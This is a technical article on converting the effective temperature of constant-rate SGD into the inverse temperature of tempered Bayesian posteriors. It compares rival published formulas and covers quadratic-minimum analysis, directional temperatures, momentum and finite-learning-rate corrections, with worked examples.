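# Matching SGD's effective temperature to the inverse temperature of tempered Bayesian posteriors

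## SGD noise, tempered posteriors and how to compare their temperatures

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic algorithm for training neural networks, lowers a loss function in small steps. It estimates the direction of each step from a small random batch of training examples, because using the full training set every time would take too much computation. If the learning rate (the step size) shrinks towards zero, the errors in these estimates average out and the parameters settle at a minimum. If it stays constant, the parameters keep moving around the minimum, and they range more widely when the learning rate is larger or the batch is smaller.

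Ordinary training returns a single setting of a model's parameters, whereas Bayesian statistics describes the fitted model by a probability distribution over all settings, called the posterior. SGD also produces a distribution over parameters if it runs long enough, because the parameters keep moving. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) describes how constant-rate SGD eventually samples from a fixed distribution, whose spread grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the batch size. In general that distribution is at best a tempered posterior, meaning a posterior sharpened or flattened by a temperature. Matching the two means finding the temperature that corresponds to a given learning rate and batch size.

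Comparing SGD's temperature with Bayesian temperatures matters because Bayesian work already uses several. Some Bayesian neural networks predict best at temperatures below one, which is called the cold-posterior effect. Sumio Watanabe's model-selection criterion WBIC uses an inverse temperature of 1/log n for n training examples. Researchers must also choose a sampler temperature when they estimate how degenerate a trained network is. Comparing any of these with SGD's temperature requires common units, but published formulas for SGD's temperature differ by factors of 2, n and even n².

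### The update and its noise

Let n be the number of training examples, B the batch size, η the learning rate and d the number of parameters. The loss ℓ_i(w) of example i is the negative log of the probability that the model with parameters w gives to that example, and L_n(w) is the average of these losses over the training set. One step of SGD is

w ← w − η ĝ(w), where ĝ(w) = (1/B) Σ ∇ℓ_i(w), summed over the batch.

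On average ĝ equals the true gradient ∇L_n, and its error is the gradient noise. Let C(w) be the d × d covariance matrix of single-example gradients at w, which records how much each component varies from example to example and how the components vary together. Averaging over B examples gives noise with covariance C(w)/B. If the batch contains no repeats, this covariance is multiplied by a factor of about 1 − B/n, which is close to one for small batches and falls to zero when the batch is the whole training set. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017) derive this factor in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*.

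The noise is roughly Gaussian for batches of reasonable size, by the central limit theorem. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, looked at the gradient of one output weight in a small, newly initialised network. Its distribution had two peaks over single examples, but only one over batches of 30, where it was still slightly skewed.

Each step therefore moves w downhill by η∇L_n and adds a random kick of covariance η²C/B. Measure training time t so that one step takes time η. One unit of time then holds 1/η steps, whose kicks add up to a covariance of ηC/B, and the learning rate and batch size enter only through their ratio. In continuous time this becomes the stochastic differential equation

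dw = −∇L_n(w) dt + √(η/B) C(w)^{1/2} dW,

where W is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk.

Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, tested the claim that only the ratio η/B matters. They trained VGG11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10's small photographs, once with η = 0.001 and B = 128 and once with both five times larger. The learning curves were similar. When they increased the batch size from 50, scaling η in proportion to B reproduced the original curve better than scaling it with the square root of B.

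The continuous equation is an approximation. *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) notes that the correct limit keeps η/B fixed while η and B go to zero together. If η alone goes to zero, the noise term vanishes. The approximation also breaks down when steps are large. In Smith and Le's small network, the best test accuracy began to drop once η reached about 3.

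### The tempered posterior

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior density φ(w) by the probability of the data. Since log-probabilities add up over examples and L_n is their average, the posterior is proportional to φ(w) exp(−n L_n(w)). The tempered posterior has one more number in the exponent:

p_β(w) ∝ φ(w) exp(−nβ L_n(w)).

Here β is the inverse temperature and T = 1/β is the temperature. Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. When T is below 1, the posterior is "cold" and concentrates on parameters that fit the training set well. When T is above 1, it is "warm" and spreads out towards the prior.

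The product nβ multiplies the average loss in the tempered posterior. It is the best unit for comparing temperatures because the SGD update contains the average loss but not n. A tempered posterior with nβ = 500 weights the training set as if it had 500 examples, whatever n is.

### Langevin dynamics

The link between a noisy process and a distribution of this kind comes from physics. Langevin dynamics is downhill motion plus noise of constant and equal size in every direction:

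dw = −∇L(w) dt + √(2τ) dW.

Its stationary distribution, the one it settles into and then keeps, is proportional to exp(−L(w)/τ). To see why, let ρ(w) be the density of the process at w. The downhill drift carries probability along −∇L at a rate ρ∇L. The noise spreads probability from dense places to sparse ones at a rate τ∇ρ. The two flows cancel everywhere when τ∇ρ = −ρ∇L, which is the same as ∇ log ρ = −∇L/τ, and the solution is ρ ∝ exp(−L/τ). (The loss must rise far from the minimum, or the parameters must stay in a bounded region; otherwise the density has no finite total.)

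With L = L_n, this distribution matches the tempered posterior with a flat prior when 1/τ = nβ, so **τ = T/n**. The ordinary posterior corresponds to τ = 1/n, which is very small for any modern training set.

A calculation by Jastrzębski and colleagues shows what the temperature does. Suppose the process has run long enough to visit two minima, A and B, with losses L_A and L_B and Hessians (matrices of second derivatives) H_A and H_B. Approximating each basin by a Gaussian, the odds of finding the process in A are

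p_A/p_B = √(det H_B / det H_A) · exp((L_B − L_A)/τ).

The square root favours the wider minimum and the exponential favours the deeper one. For two equally wide minima whose average losses differ by 0.001, with n = 50,000, the odds for the deeper one are e⁵⁰ to 1 at T = 1 and about 12 to 1 at T = 20. The formula applies only after a time that can be exponentially long, and no real training run lasts that long, so in practice it describes movement within one basin better than the choice between basins.

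Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) turns this into an algorithm. Welling and Teh proposed it in 2011, and Smith, Duckworth and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic natural gradient descent draws posterior samples in function space*, credit it as the first method to draw posterior samples from minibatch gradients. With step size ε, and ξ a fresh vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, the update is

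w ← w − ε ĝ(w) + √(2ετ) ξ.

To include a prior, one adds the gradient of −τ log φ(w) to ĝ. Unlike in SGD, the step size ε and the temperature τ are chosen separately. The added noise has variance 2ετ per step, while the minibatch noise has covariance ε²C/B, which shrinks faster as ε falls, so with a small enough step the actual temperature is close to the chosen τ.

At a finite step size ε, minibatch noise also contributes to the sampler's temperature. If this noise has variance σ² in every direction, its variance adds to that of the injected noise, and the sampler runs at τ + εσ²/(2B) instead of τ. SGD is the case where τ is zero, so only the second term remains. *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (Duffield, Donatella et al., 2024), whose software runs SGD and Langevin samplers in one framework, treats SGD as the zero-temperature limit of sampling. This is consistent with SGD having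 a nonzero effective temperature, because the paper's temperature measures the noise the user adds, while the temperature discussed here comes from the noise already in the gradients.

### The match when noise is equal in every direction

Suppose that C(w) = σ²I at every w, where I is the identity matrix: single-example gradients vary by the same amount in every direction and everywhere in parameter space. The SGD equation is then exactly a Langevin equation with 2τ = ησ²/B. It follows that

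τ = ησ²/(2B), nβ = 2B/(ησ²), T = nησ²/(2B).

This is the simplest case in which SGD samples a tempered posterior. In practice, gradient noise differs greatly between directions (Chaudhari and Soatto measured covariance matrices whose rank was about 1% of their dimension), and it also changes with the weights.

Even in the simple case, the temperature depends on σ² as well as η/B. Here σ² is the variance of one component of a single example's gradient, and it depends on the model, the data and the scale of the parameters. For example, if we replace w by u = w/10, the network computes the same functions, but every gradient with respect to u is ten times larger, so σ² is a hundred times larger. SGD on u with the same η and B therefore samples at a hundred times the temperature.

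With n = 50,000, B = 128 and η = 0.1, the formula gives T = 19.5σ². SGD would then sample a very warm posterior if σ² were 1, a cold one (T of about 0.2) if σ² were 0.01, and the ordinary posterior (T = 1) if σ² were about 0.05. The learning rate and batch size alone don't determine which case holds. Chaudhari and Soatto make a similar point when they recommend keeping η/B times the average eigenvalue of the noise covariance constant across datasets and architectures. When the noise is equal in all directions, that average eigenvalue is σ², so the quantity they hold constant is 2τ.

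Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, also increases the noise. Smith and Le find that with momentum coefficient m, the noise grows as though the learning rate were η/(1 − m). The common setting m = 0.9 therefore multiplies the effective learning rate by 10, and the temperature in the example above becomes T = 195σ².

### Rival formulas in print

Papers disagree about temperature mostly because some average the loss and others sum it. If L is the average loss over n training examples, a process that samples from exp(−L/τ) also samples from exp(−nL/T), where nL is the summed loss and T = nτ. Either convention works as long as each temperature formula is used with the exponent it was derived for.

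The bare ratio η/B belongs to the average-loss family. It is the learning rate of an SGD that sums the gradients in a batch instead of averaging them, and a blog post from the trading firm Jane Street calls it the temperature for that reason. The post writes SGD's long-run distribution as exp(−E(w)/τ) with τ = η/B, leaves the energy E unspecified, and compares this distribution with a posterior written as exp(−L/(1/n)). The comparison gives the scaling rule η/B ∝ 1/n but not the constant. If the gradient noise were equal in all directions, E would be 2L/σ², and the factor 2/σ² would supply the constant.

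The scaling T ∝ η/B remains common. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) lists several studies that use it, and Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, give it for special cases such as roughly isotropic noise, which has about the same size in every direction. It is correct as long as σ² does not change between the runs being compared.

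Jastrzębski and colleagues include the variance, defining T ≡ ησ²/B, again with average loss. They print the stationary density as exp(−L/(2T)), but their differential equation gives exp(−2L/T). The printed exponent is therefore four times too small, and a temperature read from it is four times too high.

Chaudhari and Soatto use η/(2B) as the temperature and keep the noise matrix separate, so the noise variance has to be included later. They prove that the potential of SGD's stationary distribution (the function in its exponent) is the original loss L_n only if the noise is isotropic. Their statement omits a constant. For noise covariance cI, the density is proportional to exp(−βL_n/c), where their β is 2B/η, so the potential is L_n/c and equals the loss only when c = 1.

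The formulas with n in the numerator apply to summed loss. Smith and Le define a "noise scale" g ≈ ηn/B and say only that the temperature would be proportional to it if the noise were constant and isotropic. The constant of proportionality is σ²/2. In a network with 800 hidden units trained on handwritten digits, they found that the batch size with the best test accuracy grew in proportion to η over two orders of magnitude, and in proportion to n once n passed about 20,000. These results are what one would expect if accuracy peaked at a fixed value of ηn/B, but they don't determine the temperature at the peak.

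Smith and colleagues derived the expression T = ηn/(2B) for natural gradient descent, though people sometimes quote it for SGD in general. Natural gradient descent multiplies each gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. Near a good fit, that matrix resembles the noise covariance, so σ² cancels. Plain SGD doesn't multiply by this inverse, so σ² remains in its temperature.

The temperature formula in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) fits neither convention. The paper derives T = η(n − B)/(2nB), which is about η/(2B) for small batches. The derivation uses the average loss, so with unit noise this T belongs with exp(−L/T). The paper instead prints exp(−nL/T) and then summarises the temperature as proportional to η/(nB), with an extra n in the denominator that does not come from the derivation.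 Taken as a Bayesian temperature, η/(nB) is too small by a factor of n²σ²/2, which is more than a billion for 50,000 examples and σ² = 1. The paper's results on learning coefficients do not depend on this error.

| Expression in print | Loss convention | Multiply by this to get T for SGD with equal noise |
|---|---|---|
| η/B | average | nσ²/2 |
| η/(2B) | average | nσ² |
| ηn/B | summed | σ²/2 |
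| ηn/(2B) | summed | σ² |
| η/(nB) | neither | n²σ²/2 |

### What the temperature divides

A second difference is whether the prior is tempered too. The tempered posterior above raises only the likelihood to the power 1/T, while much of the literature on Bayesian neural networks tempers likelihood and prior together, as (likelihood × prior)^{1/T}. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov et al., 2021) defines it that way, as does *Priors Matter* (2025), on reinforcement learning. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel et al., 2020), which named the cold-posterior effect, uses the equivalent form exp(−U(w)/T), where exp(−U) is the full posterior. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) instead describes T as controlling how prior and likelihood interact, which fits tempering the likelihood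 alone.

A Gaussian prior with variance s² contributes |w|²/(2s²) to the exponent, and dividing that by T changes the variance to Ts². Tempering both the likelihood and the prior at temperature T is therefore the same as tempering only the likelihood at T and using a prior with variance Ts². At T = 0.01 the prior's variance is a hundred times smaller, which can matter a good deal. With a flat prior, tempering both is the same as tempering only the likelihood.

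SGD with weight decay, a penalty (γ/2)|w|² added to the average loss, tempers the likelihood and the prior together. If the noise is equal in all directions, it sets a single temperature for the loss and the penalty, so the stationary distribution is proportional to exp(−nβL_n − nβγ|w|²/2). The implied prior has variance 1/(nβγ), which grows as the temperature rises. Smith and colleagues note the same weakening of the regulariser in their setting.

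With a Gaussian likelihood, tempering is equivalent to changing the assumed label noise. Raising a Gaussian likelihood with noise variance s² to the power 1/T gives a Gaussian with noise variance Ts², so the tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior of a model that assumes noisier or cleaner labels. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, make a related argument that in Gaussian process regression, which puts a prior directly on functions, any positive temperature gives a valid posterior under a modified prior. They find no exact equivalence for classification.

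### Singular models and the learning coefficient

Classical statistics assumes that a model's loss curves upwards in every direction around its best parameters. A model is singular if this assumption fails because its Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to changes in its parameters, is degenerate at some parameters. Neural networks are singular because many different weights give the same function.

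If data come from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, a one-parameter model that sets the mean to w has an expected loss that exceeds the minimum by w²/2. A model that sets the mean to w² instead has an excess loss of w⁴/2. This second model is singular because its Fisher information, 4w², vanishes at the best parameter, w = 0. The values of w with excess loss below a small threshold a form an interval whose length is proportional to a^{1/2} for the first model and a^{1/4} for the second. Reducing a by a factor of 10,000 therefore shrinks the first interval by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 10.

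The exponent is the learning coefficient λ, which is 1/2 for the first model and 1/4 for the second. In general, the prior-weighted volume of near-optimal parameters scales as a^λ as a goes to zero, sometimes with an extra power of log(1/a). A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2. A singular model with d parameters often has a smaller λ, like a regular model with fewer parameters. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is the same exponent for the region around one trained parameter.

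The learning coefficient λ also relates the temperature to the excess loss, the measurable amount by which a sampler's loss exceeds the minimum. Under the tempered posterior with a flat prior, the average excess loss is 1/(2nβ) in the w² model and 1/(4nβ) in the w⁴ model, which is λ/(nβ) in both. For more complicated models, Cullen and colleagues give the same expression as the leading term when nβ is large. Estimating a sampler's temperature from its excess loss therefore requires knowing λ. Using d/2 for a network whose true coefficient is smaller overestimates nβ and underestimates the temperature.

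### Conversion table

The SGD rows assume noise of equal variance σ² in every direction, no momentum, and a batch much smaller than the training set. With momentum m, η becomes η/(1 − m).

| Case | τ (temperature for average loss) | T | β | nβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any tempered posterior | T/n | nτ | 1/T | 1/τ |
| Ordinary posterior | 1/n | 1 | 1 | n |
| SGLD with added noise √(2ετ) ξ, small ε | τ | nτ | 1/(nτ) | 1/τ |
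| SGD | ησ²/(2B) | nησ²/(2B) | 2B/(nησ²) | 2B/(ησ²) |
| SGD, n = 50,000, B = 128, η = 0.1, σ² = 1 | 0.00039 | 19.5 | 0.051 | 2,560 |
| The same with σ² = 0.01 | 0.0000039 | 0.195 | 5.12 | 256,000 |

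## Constant-learning-rate SGD near a quadratic minimum

The formula T = nησ²/(2B) assumes that gradient noise has equal variance in every direction, which is not true of neural networks. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review article, the noise covariance in many large networks aligns with the Hessian of the loss. An exact solution still exists for unequal noise if the noise covariance is roughly constant and the loss is roughly quadratic near a minimum. *A Variational Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2016) gives a first version of this solution, and *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* gives the full one. The solution leads to a separate temperature for each direction in parameter space and a single temperature that fits best overall.

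### Four assumptions

Let w* be the minimum, H the Hessian there, and u = w − w* the displacement from the minimum. Mandt and colleagues assume that:

1. The gradient noise is Gaussian with covariance C(w)/B.
2. C(w) barely changes over the region that SGD visits, so a constant matrix C can replace it.
3. The steps are small enough for the continuous equation to stand in for the discrete update.
4. The loss in that region is quadratic, L_n(w) = L_n(w*) + ½uᵀHu, and curves upwards in every direction.

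Each example's loss includes an equal share of the negative log prior, so exp(−nL_n) is proportional to the full posterior and a temperature applies to both the prior and the likelihood.

The assumptions often fail early in training, when SGD is still far from a minimum. They should hold approximately once it is close to one, and SGD starts to sample from its stationary distribution when the average gradient is small compared with the noise. Because escapes over a high barrier are slow, SGD can settle into a distribution around one deep minimum long before it leaves.

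### The stationary covariance

Under these assumptions the continuous equation for SGD becomes

du = −Hu dt + √(η/B) C^{1/2} dW.

This is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a pull back to the centre that grows in proportion to the distance. Its stationary distribution is a Gaussian centred on w*, so the only unknown is the covariance Σ. Over a short time dt the pull changes the covariance by −(HΣ + ΣH)dt and the noise adds (η/B)C dt. In the stationary state the two changes cancel:

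**HΣ + ΣH = (η/B)C.**

Along an eigenvector of H, let h be the curvature of the loss and c the variance of the single-example gradient noise. The equation gives 2h × variance = ηc/B, so SGD's variance in that direction is ηc/(2Bh). Off-diagonal entries of C between two such directions make SGD's movements along them correlated but don't change these variances.

*Tuning Stochastic Gradient Algorithms for Statistical Inference via Large-Sample Asymptotics* (Negrea, Yang et al., 2022) proves a version of this result without assuming Gaussian gradient noise or a convex loss. It shows that if the learning rate shrinks as n grows, the rescaled path of SGD converges to an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process with the covariance above. The proof keeps the number of parameters fixed while n grows, so it suits classical statistical models better than networks with more parameters than training examples.

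### The best single temperature

Near the minimum, the tempered posterior with a flat prior is also a Gaussian centred on w*, with covariance (T/n)H⁻¹. Mandt and colleagues looked for the learning rate that brings SGD's distribution q as close as possible to the ordinary posterior p. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(q/p) over samples from q. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For two Gaussians with the same centre,

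KL(q‖p) = ½[nβ Tr(HΣ) − log det(nβH) − log det Σ − d].

Taking the trace of the covariance equation gives Tr(HΣ) = η Tr(C)/(2B), so the unknown Σ drops out of the first term. Also, Σ is proportional to η/B, so log det Σ equals d log(η/B) plus a constant. At β = 1, the part of the divergence that depends on the learning rate is therefore

½[nη Tr(C)/(2B) − d log(η/B)],

and it is smallest at

**η = 2Bd/(n Tr C).**

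Now suppose that the learning rate is already fixed, as it is in ordinary training, and look for the β whose tempered posterior is closest to SGD. The part that depends on β is ½[nβ Tr(HΣ) − d log β]. Its minimum is at β = d/(n Tr(HΣ)), which gives

**T = nη Tr(C)/(2Bd).**

We call this the trace temperature. It is the equal-noise formula with σ² replaced by Tr(C)/d, the noise variance averaged over the parameters. It equals 1 exactly when η has the value that Mandt and colleagues derived.

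### A temperature for each direction

In a direction with curvature h, the tempered posterior has variance T/(nh) and SGD has variance ηc/(2Bh). They are equal when

**T = nηc/(2B).**

The curvature cancels because it narrows both distributions by the same factor. Each direction's temperature depends only on the noise in that direction, and the trace temperature is the average over all d directions.

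SGD samples a true tempered posterior only if a single T works in every direction. Putting Σ = (T/n)H⁻¹ into the covariance equation gives (2T/n)I = (η/B)C, so C must be a multiple of the identity, meaning the noise is equal in all directions, as in the simplest case. People often cite the analysis for a stronger claim. Cullen and colleagues, for instance, cite it for the statement that small-step, small-batch SGD has a tempered posterior as its equilibrium, but this also requires the noise to be equal in all directions.

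The KL divergence that remains at the trace temperature measures how far SGD is from any tempered posterior. If H and C have the same eigenvectors, the formula above reduces to

KL = (d/2) log(A/G),

where A is the arithmetic mean of the directional temperatures (the trace temperature) and G is their geometric mean. The divergence is zero when all the temperatures are equal, and for a given spread of temperatures it grows in proportion to the number of parameters. A direction with no noise has temperature zero, which makes the divergence infinite. For this reason Mandt and colleagues assume that C has full rank. At the rank of about 1% that Chaudhari and Soatto measured, the noisy directions would be on average a hundred times hotter than the trace temperature, while SGD would hardly move in the others.

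The choice of divergence also affects the answer. If one averages log(p/q) over the posterior instead, Mandt and colleagues find an optimal learning rate of 2B Tr(C⁻¹)/(nd), provided that H and C share eigenvectors. With T free, minimizing this reversed divergence gives the harmonic mean of the directional temperatures, which the coldest directions dominate. The trace temperature is easier to compute because it requires only the total noise, not the inverse of a huge, nearly singular matrix.

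### When the noise matches the curvature

A model is well specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces the distribution that generated the data. At that setting, the covariance of the single-example gradients equals the Hessian of the expected loss, and both equal the Fisher information matrix. With C = H, the covariance equation has the solution

Σ = (η/(2B)) I.

If the model is well specified, SGD spreads equally in all directions, whereas the posterior is wider in directions where the loss is flatter. The temperature in a direction of curvature h is nηh/(2B), which is higher in steeper directions, so SGD matches a tempered posterior only if all the curvatures are equal. This is awkward for the Bayesian reading of SGD, because a well-specified model is usually the favourable case in statistics.

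If the model is wrong, C and H can differ. *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zantedeschi and Muthuraman, 2026) fitted a logistic model to 50,000 observations generated from a probit model. Across 800 batches of 256 examples drawn at the best-fitting parameters, the covariance of the batch gradients agreed with the single-example covariance divided by 256 to within about 5%, even though the model's curvature followed a different matrix. The temperatures should therefore be computed from C itself when it can be measured. The paper also simulated a two-dimensional Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process and found that noise of equal strength in every direction, with the same trace, does not reproduce the process's directional structure.

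### A worked example

*Stochastic Gradient Descent Distribution versus Posterior*, an online tutorial, runs SGD on a model small enough to check by hand. The data are 200 draws from a standard normal distribution. The model is a normal distribution whose parameters are its mean a and the logarithm of its standard deviation σ. The batch size is 10 and the learning rate is 0.1.

For a data point x, the gradient of the loss is −(x − a)/σ² with respect to a and 1 − (x − a)²/σ² with respect to log σ. At a = 0 and σ = 1, these become −x and 1 − x², which are uncorrelated and have variances 1 and 2. The curvatures are also 1 and 2, as expected in a well-specified model. The actual sample of 200 shifts all of these numbers slightly. Since nη/(2B) = 200 × 0.1/20 = 1, each temperature equals the corresponding noise variance.

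| | Mean a | log σ |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature h | 1 | 2 |
| Noise variance c | 1 | 2 |
| Variance under SGD, ηc/(2Bh) | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Variance under the ordinary posterior, 1/(nh) | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| Temperature, nηc/(2B) | 1 | 2 |

The trace temperature is 1.5. A tempered posterior at that temperature has variances of 0.0075 in the mean and 0.00375 in log σ, so SGD is too narrow in the first direction and too wide in the second. The remaining KL divergence is only 0.06, because there are just two directions and their temperatures differ only by a factor of two. Minimizing the reversed divergence instead gives the harmonic mean, 1.33. Lowering the learning rate to 0.067 would bring the trace temperature to 1, with temperatures of 0.67 in the mean and 1.33 in log σ.

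The tutorial presents η = 2B/n, which is 0.1 here, as the learning rate at which SGD samples the posterior. Its derivation correctly finds that Σ is a multiple of the identity, but then writes the density as exp(−L_n/τ) with τ = η/(2B), which would require Σ to be a multiple of H⁻¹. Its covariance equation also lacks a factor of η, because its differential equation has drift per step but noise per unit of rescaled time. Without that factor, the variances come out as 0.05 instead of 0.005. The tutorial describes the match between SGD and the posterior as excellent, based on a plot in which 195,000 steps of SGD lie close to the posterior's contours. According to the table above, however, the standard deviation of log σ, one of the two directions, should be about 40% larger under SGD than under the posterior (0.071 versus 0.050).

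### What Mandt, Hoffman and Blei measured

Mandt and colleagues tested the theory on three public datasets, using linear regression to predict wine ratings and protein structure, and logistic regression to classify pixels as skin. They rescaled the features to unit length and set the learning rate to 2Bd/(n Tr C). The covariance of SGD's iterates agreed very well with the solution of the covariance equation.

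To compare SGD with the posterior, they fitted a Gaussian to the SGD iterates, approximated the posterior by another Gaussian, and computed the KL divergence between the two. They did the same for SGLD at the largest stable learning rate and for SGD with a full preconditioner, which replaces the learning rate with a matrix that makes the temperature the same in every direction.

| Dataset | n | Features | B | KL, plain SGD | KL, full preconditioner | KL, SGLD |
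|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 4,898 | 11 | 100 | 18.7 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Protein | 45,730 | 8 | 100 | 1,000.9 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Skin | 245,057 | 3 | 10,000 | 0.471 | 0.005 | 0.905 |

The covariance equation can predict SGD well even when SGD approximates the posterior badly. On the protein data, the theory's best single learning rate leaves a divergence of about 1,000 between SGD and the posterior, and the preconditioner reduces it to 1.8. Unequal temperatures probably explain the larger divergence, since the preconditioner removes them.

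The size of the protein figure is still odd. With eight parameters, (d/2) log(A/G) reaches 1,000 only if the arithmetic mean of the temperatures is e²⁵⁰ times the geometric mean, which is not credible. The table does not specify which way round the divergence is taken, so the figure may be the reversed divergence. That contains the sum of 1/T over the directions, and a single direction at a temperature of about 1/2,000 would produce the reported number. SGD may also not have had time to settle in the flattest directions. In either case the number is good evidence of a poor match, but one can't convert it into a spread of temperatures.

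On the wine data, even preconditioned SGD did not quite match the posterior. Mandt and colleagues attribute this to the finite step size. They explain that a small dataset has a broad posterior, and matching it takes a large learning rate.

These results are consistent with the theory of Negrea and colleagues, who list settings that reproduce the posterior in the large-sample limit. Their list includes preconditioned SGD and several versions of SGLD, but not plain SGD with a single learning rate.

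### Averaging the iterates

Averaging SGD's parameters over a window of steps changes their temperatures. Mandt and colleagues consider a well-specified model with C = H and average over one pass through the data, which takes n/B steps. They argue that if η/B is large enough, the averages have covariance close to H⁻¹/n, the covariance of the ordinary posterior.

Their formula for the averaged covariance translates into temperatures. In a direction where SGD itself has temperature T, the averaged iterates have temperature

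1 − (1 − e^{−2T})/(2T).

This temperature is close to 1 when T is large, and close to T when T is small. In the worked example, temperatures of 1 and 2 become 0.57 and 0.75, so one pass of averaging yields a cold posterior. Mandt and colleagues concluded that under some conditions averaging generates one true posterior sample per pass. Negrea and colleagues call this wrong because the neglected terms are not small after a single pass, and their simulations show the same discrepancy. The settings of the original experiment also support their criticism. With n = 10,000, B = 10, η = 0.003 and curvatures near 1, the formula gives a temperature of 0.68, so the averaged variance should be about a third smaller than the posterior's. Mandt and colleagues reported a slight bias in the smallest variance.

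### An identity that does not need a quadratic loss

One relation between SGD and temperature still holds when the loss is not quadratic and the noise is not constant. It involves the average of (w − w*)·∇L_n(w), the dot product of the displacement and the gradient.

For SGD, consider the squared distance |w − w*|². One step changes it by −2η(w − w*)·ĝ + η²|ĝ|². In a stationary state its average stays the same, so these two terms cancel on average. The mean of ĝ is ∇L_n and the mean of |ĝ|² is Tr(C)/B + |∇L_n|², which gives

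E[(w − w*)·∇L_n] = (η/2) E[Tr(C)/B + |∇L_n|²].

Yaida (2018), in *Fluctuation-dissipation relations for stochastic gradient descent*, derived this relation for any stationary distribution and any form of batch noise. For small steps, the squared mean gradient is negligible next to the noise, so the right-hand side becomes η E[Tr C]/(2B).

For the tempered posterior with a flat prior, the density p satisfies ∇p = −nβ p∇L_n. The average of (w − w*)·∇L_n is therefore −1/(nβ) times the integral of (w − w*)·∇p. Integrating by parts turns that integral into −d, so

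**E[(w − w*)·∇L_n] = d/(nβ) = dT/n.**

Equating the two results gives T = nη E[Tr C]/(2Bd). This is the trace temperature with C averaged over the parameters that SGD visits.

For singular models, the identity lets one infer a temperature without knowing λ, unlike the average excess loss, λT/n. The quantity (w − w*)·∇L_n is twice the excess loss for a quadratic loss and four times the excess loss for the w⁴ loss of the singular example, so its average is T/n in both one-parameter models.

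The match is still between two averages, and many distributions other than tempered posteriors satisfy it. The posterior must also have a density with a finite integral, and SGD must have a stationary state. Yaida notes that SGD has no stationary state on unregularised cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, because the weights keep growing to make the predictions more confident. Yaida added weight decay to prevent this and found that the relation held in tests with batches of 100 on a fully connected network for handwritten digits and a convolutional network for CIFAR-10.

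### Momentum

Momentum changes the scale of the stationary distribution but not its shape. Mandt and colleagues solved the equations for position and velocity together. Their covariance equation is the same as before, but with the effective learning rate that Smith and Le found for momentum coefficient m:

HΣ + ΣH = (η/((1 − m)B)) C.

Momentum raises the temperature in every direction by the same factor. At m = 0.9, the temperatures in the worked example become 10 and 20, and their ratio is still 2. Momentum therefore can't make SGD more or less like a tempered posterior. Many combinations of η, B and m lead to the same distribution, though they differ in stability and in how quickly the parameters move.

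Yaida's relation also has a momentum version, which replaces (η/2)E|ĝ|² with (1 + m)(η/2)E|v|², where v is the velocity. If the noise is independent from step to step and dominates the gradient, E|v|² is about Tr(C)/(B(1 − m²)), which again gives the factor 1/(1 − m).

### Corrections for a finite learning rate

The remaining assumption to remove is that steps are small. Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2021), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, solved the discrete update directly. One step takes u to (I − ηH)u minus η times the noise, so a stationary covariance must satisfy Σ = (I − ηH)Σ(I − ηH) + η²C/B. Rearranging gives

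HΣ + ΣH − ηHΣH = (η/B)C.

The extra term makes SGD hotter than the continuous theory predicts. In a direction of curvature h, the temperature becomes

T = nηc/(2B) × 1/(1 − ηh/2).

The curvature no longer cancels completely, and the temperature rises most in steep directions. The correction raises it by 5% at ηh = 0.1 and doubles it at ηh = 1. The temperature grows without limit as ηh approaches 2, and SGD diverges beyond 2. The trace temperature becomes (nη/(2Bd)) Tr[(I − ηH/2)⁻¹C].

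Liu and colleagues checked this with 10,000 runs of 1,000 steps each on a one-dimensional quadratic loss. The discrete formula matched the measured variance at every stable learning rate, while the continuous formula underestimated it and failed to predict the divergence at ηh = 2. They also ran linear regression on 1,000 data points with batches of 100, assuming C = H. The discrete formula slightly overestimated the measured variance but was again much closer to it than the continuous one. The overestimate probably arose because the noise covariance was only approximately equal to H.

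In the worked example, the finite step raises the two temperatures to 1.05 and 2.22. The tutorial draws its batches of 10 from 200 points without replacement, which reduces the noise by about 5% and brings the temperatures to about 1.00 and 2.11, with a trace temperature of about 1.56. Liu and colleagues also give an equation for the learning rate that best matches the posterior when C is proportional to H. In this example its solution is 0.066, compared with 0.067 from the simple formula, so neither correction matters much at this scale.

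With momentum, the correction factor becomes 1/(1 − ηh/(2(1 + m))), and a stationary state requires ηh < 2(1 + m). In a test at ηh = 2.75, where SGD without momentum would diverge, the variance stayed finite for m above 0.375, as the formula predicts.

One passage of the paper contradicts this result. It replaces H with H + (η/2)H² in SGD's effective loss at a finite learning rate, and describes the added term as a kind of weight decay that holds the parameters closer to the minimum. But the paper's covariance equation gives H − (η/2)H² for equal noise, so a larger learning rate weakens the confinement in steep directions, which raises the temperature.

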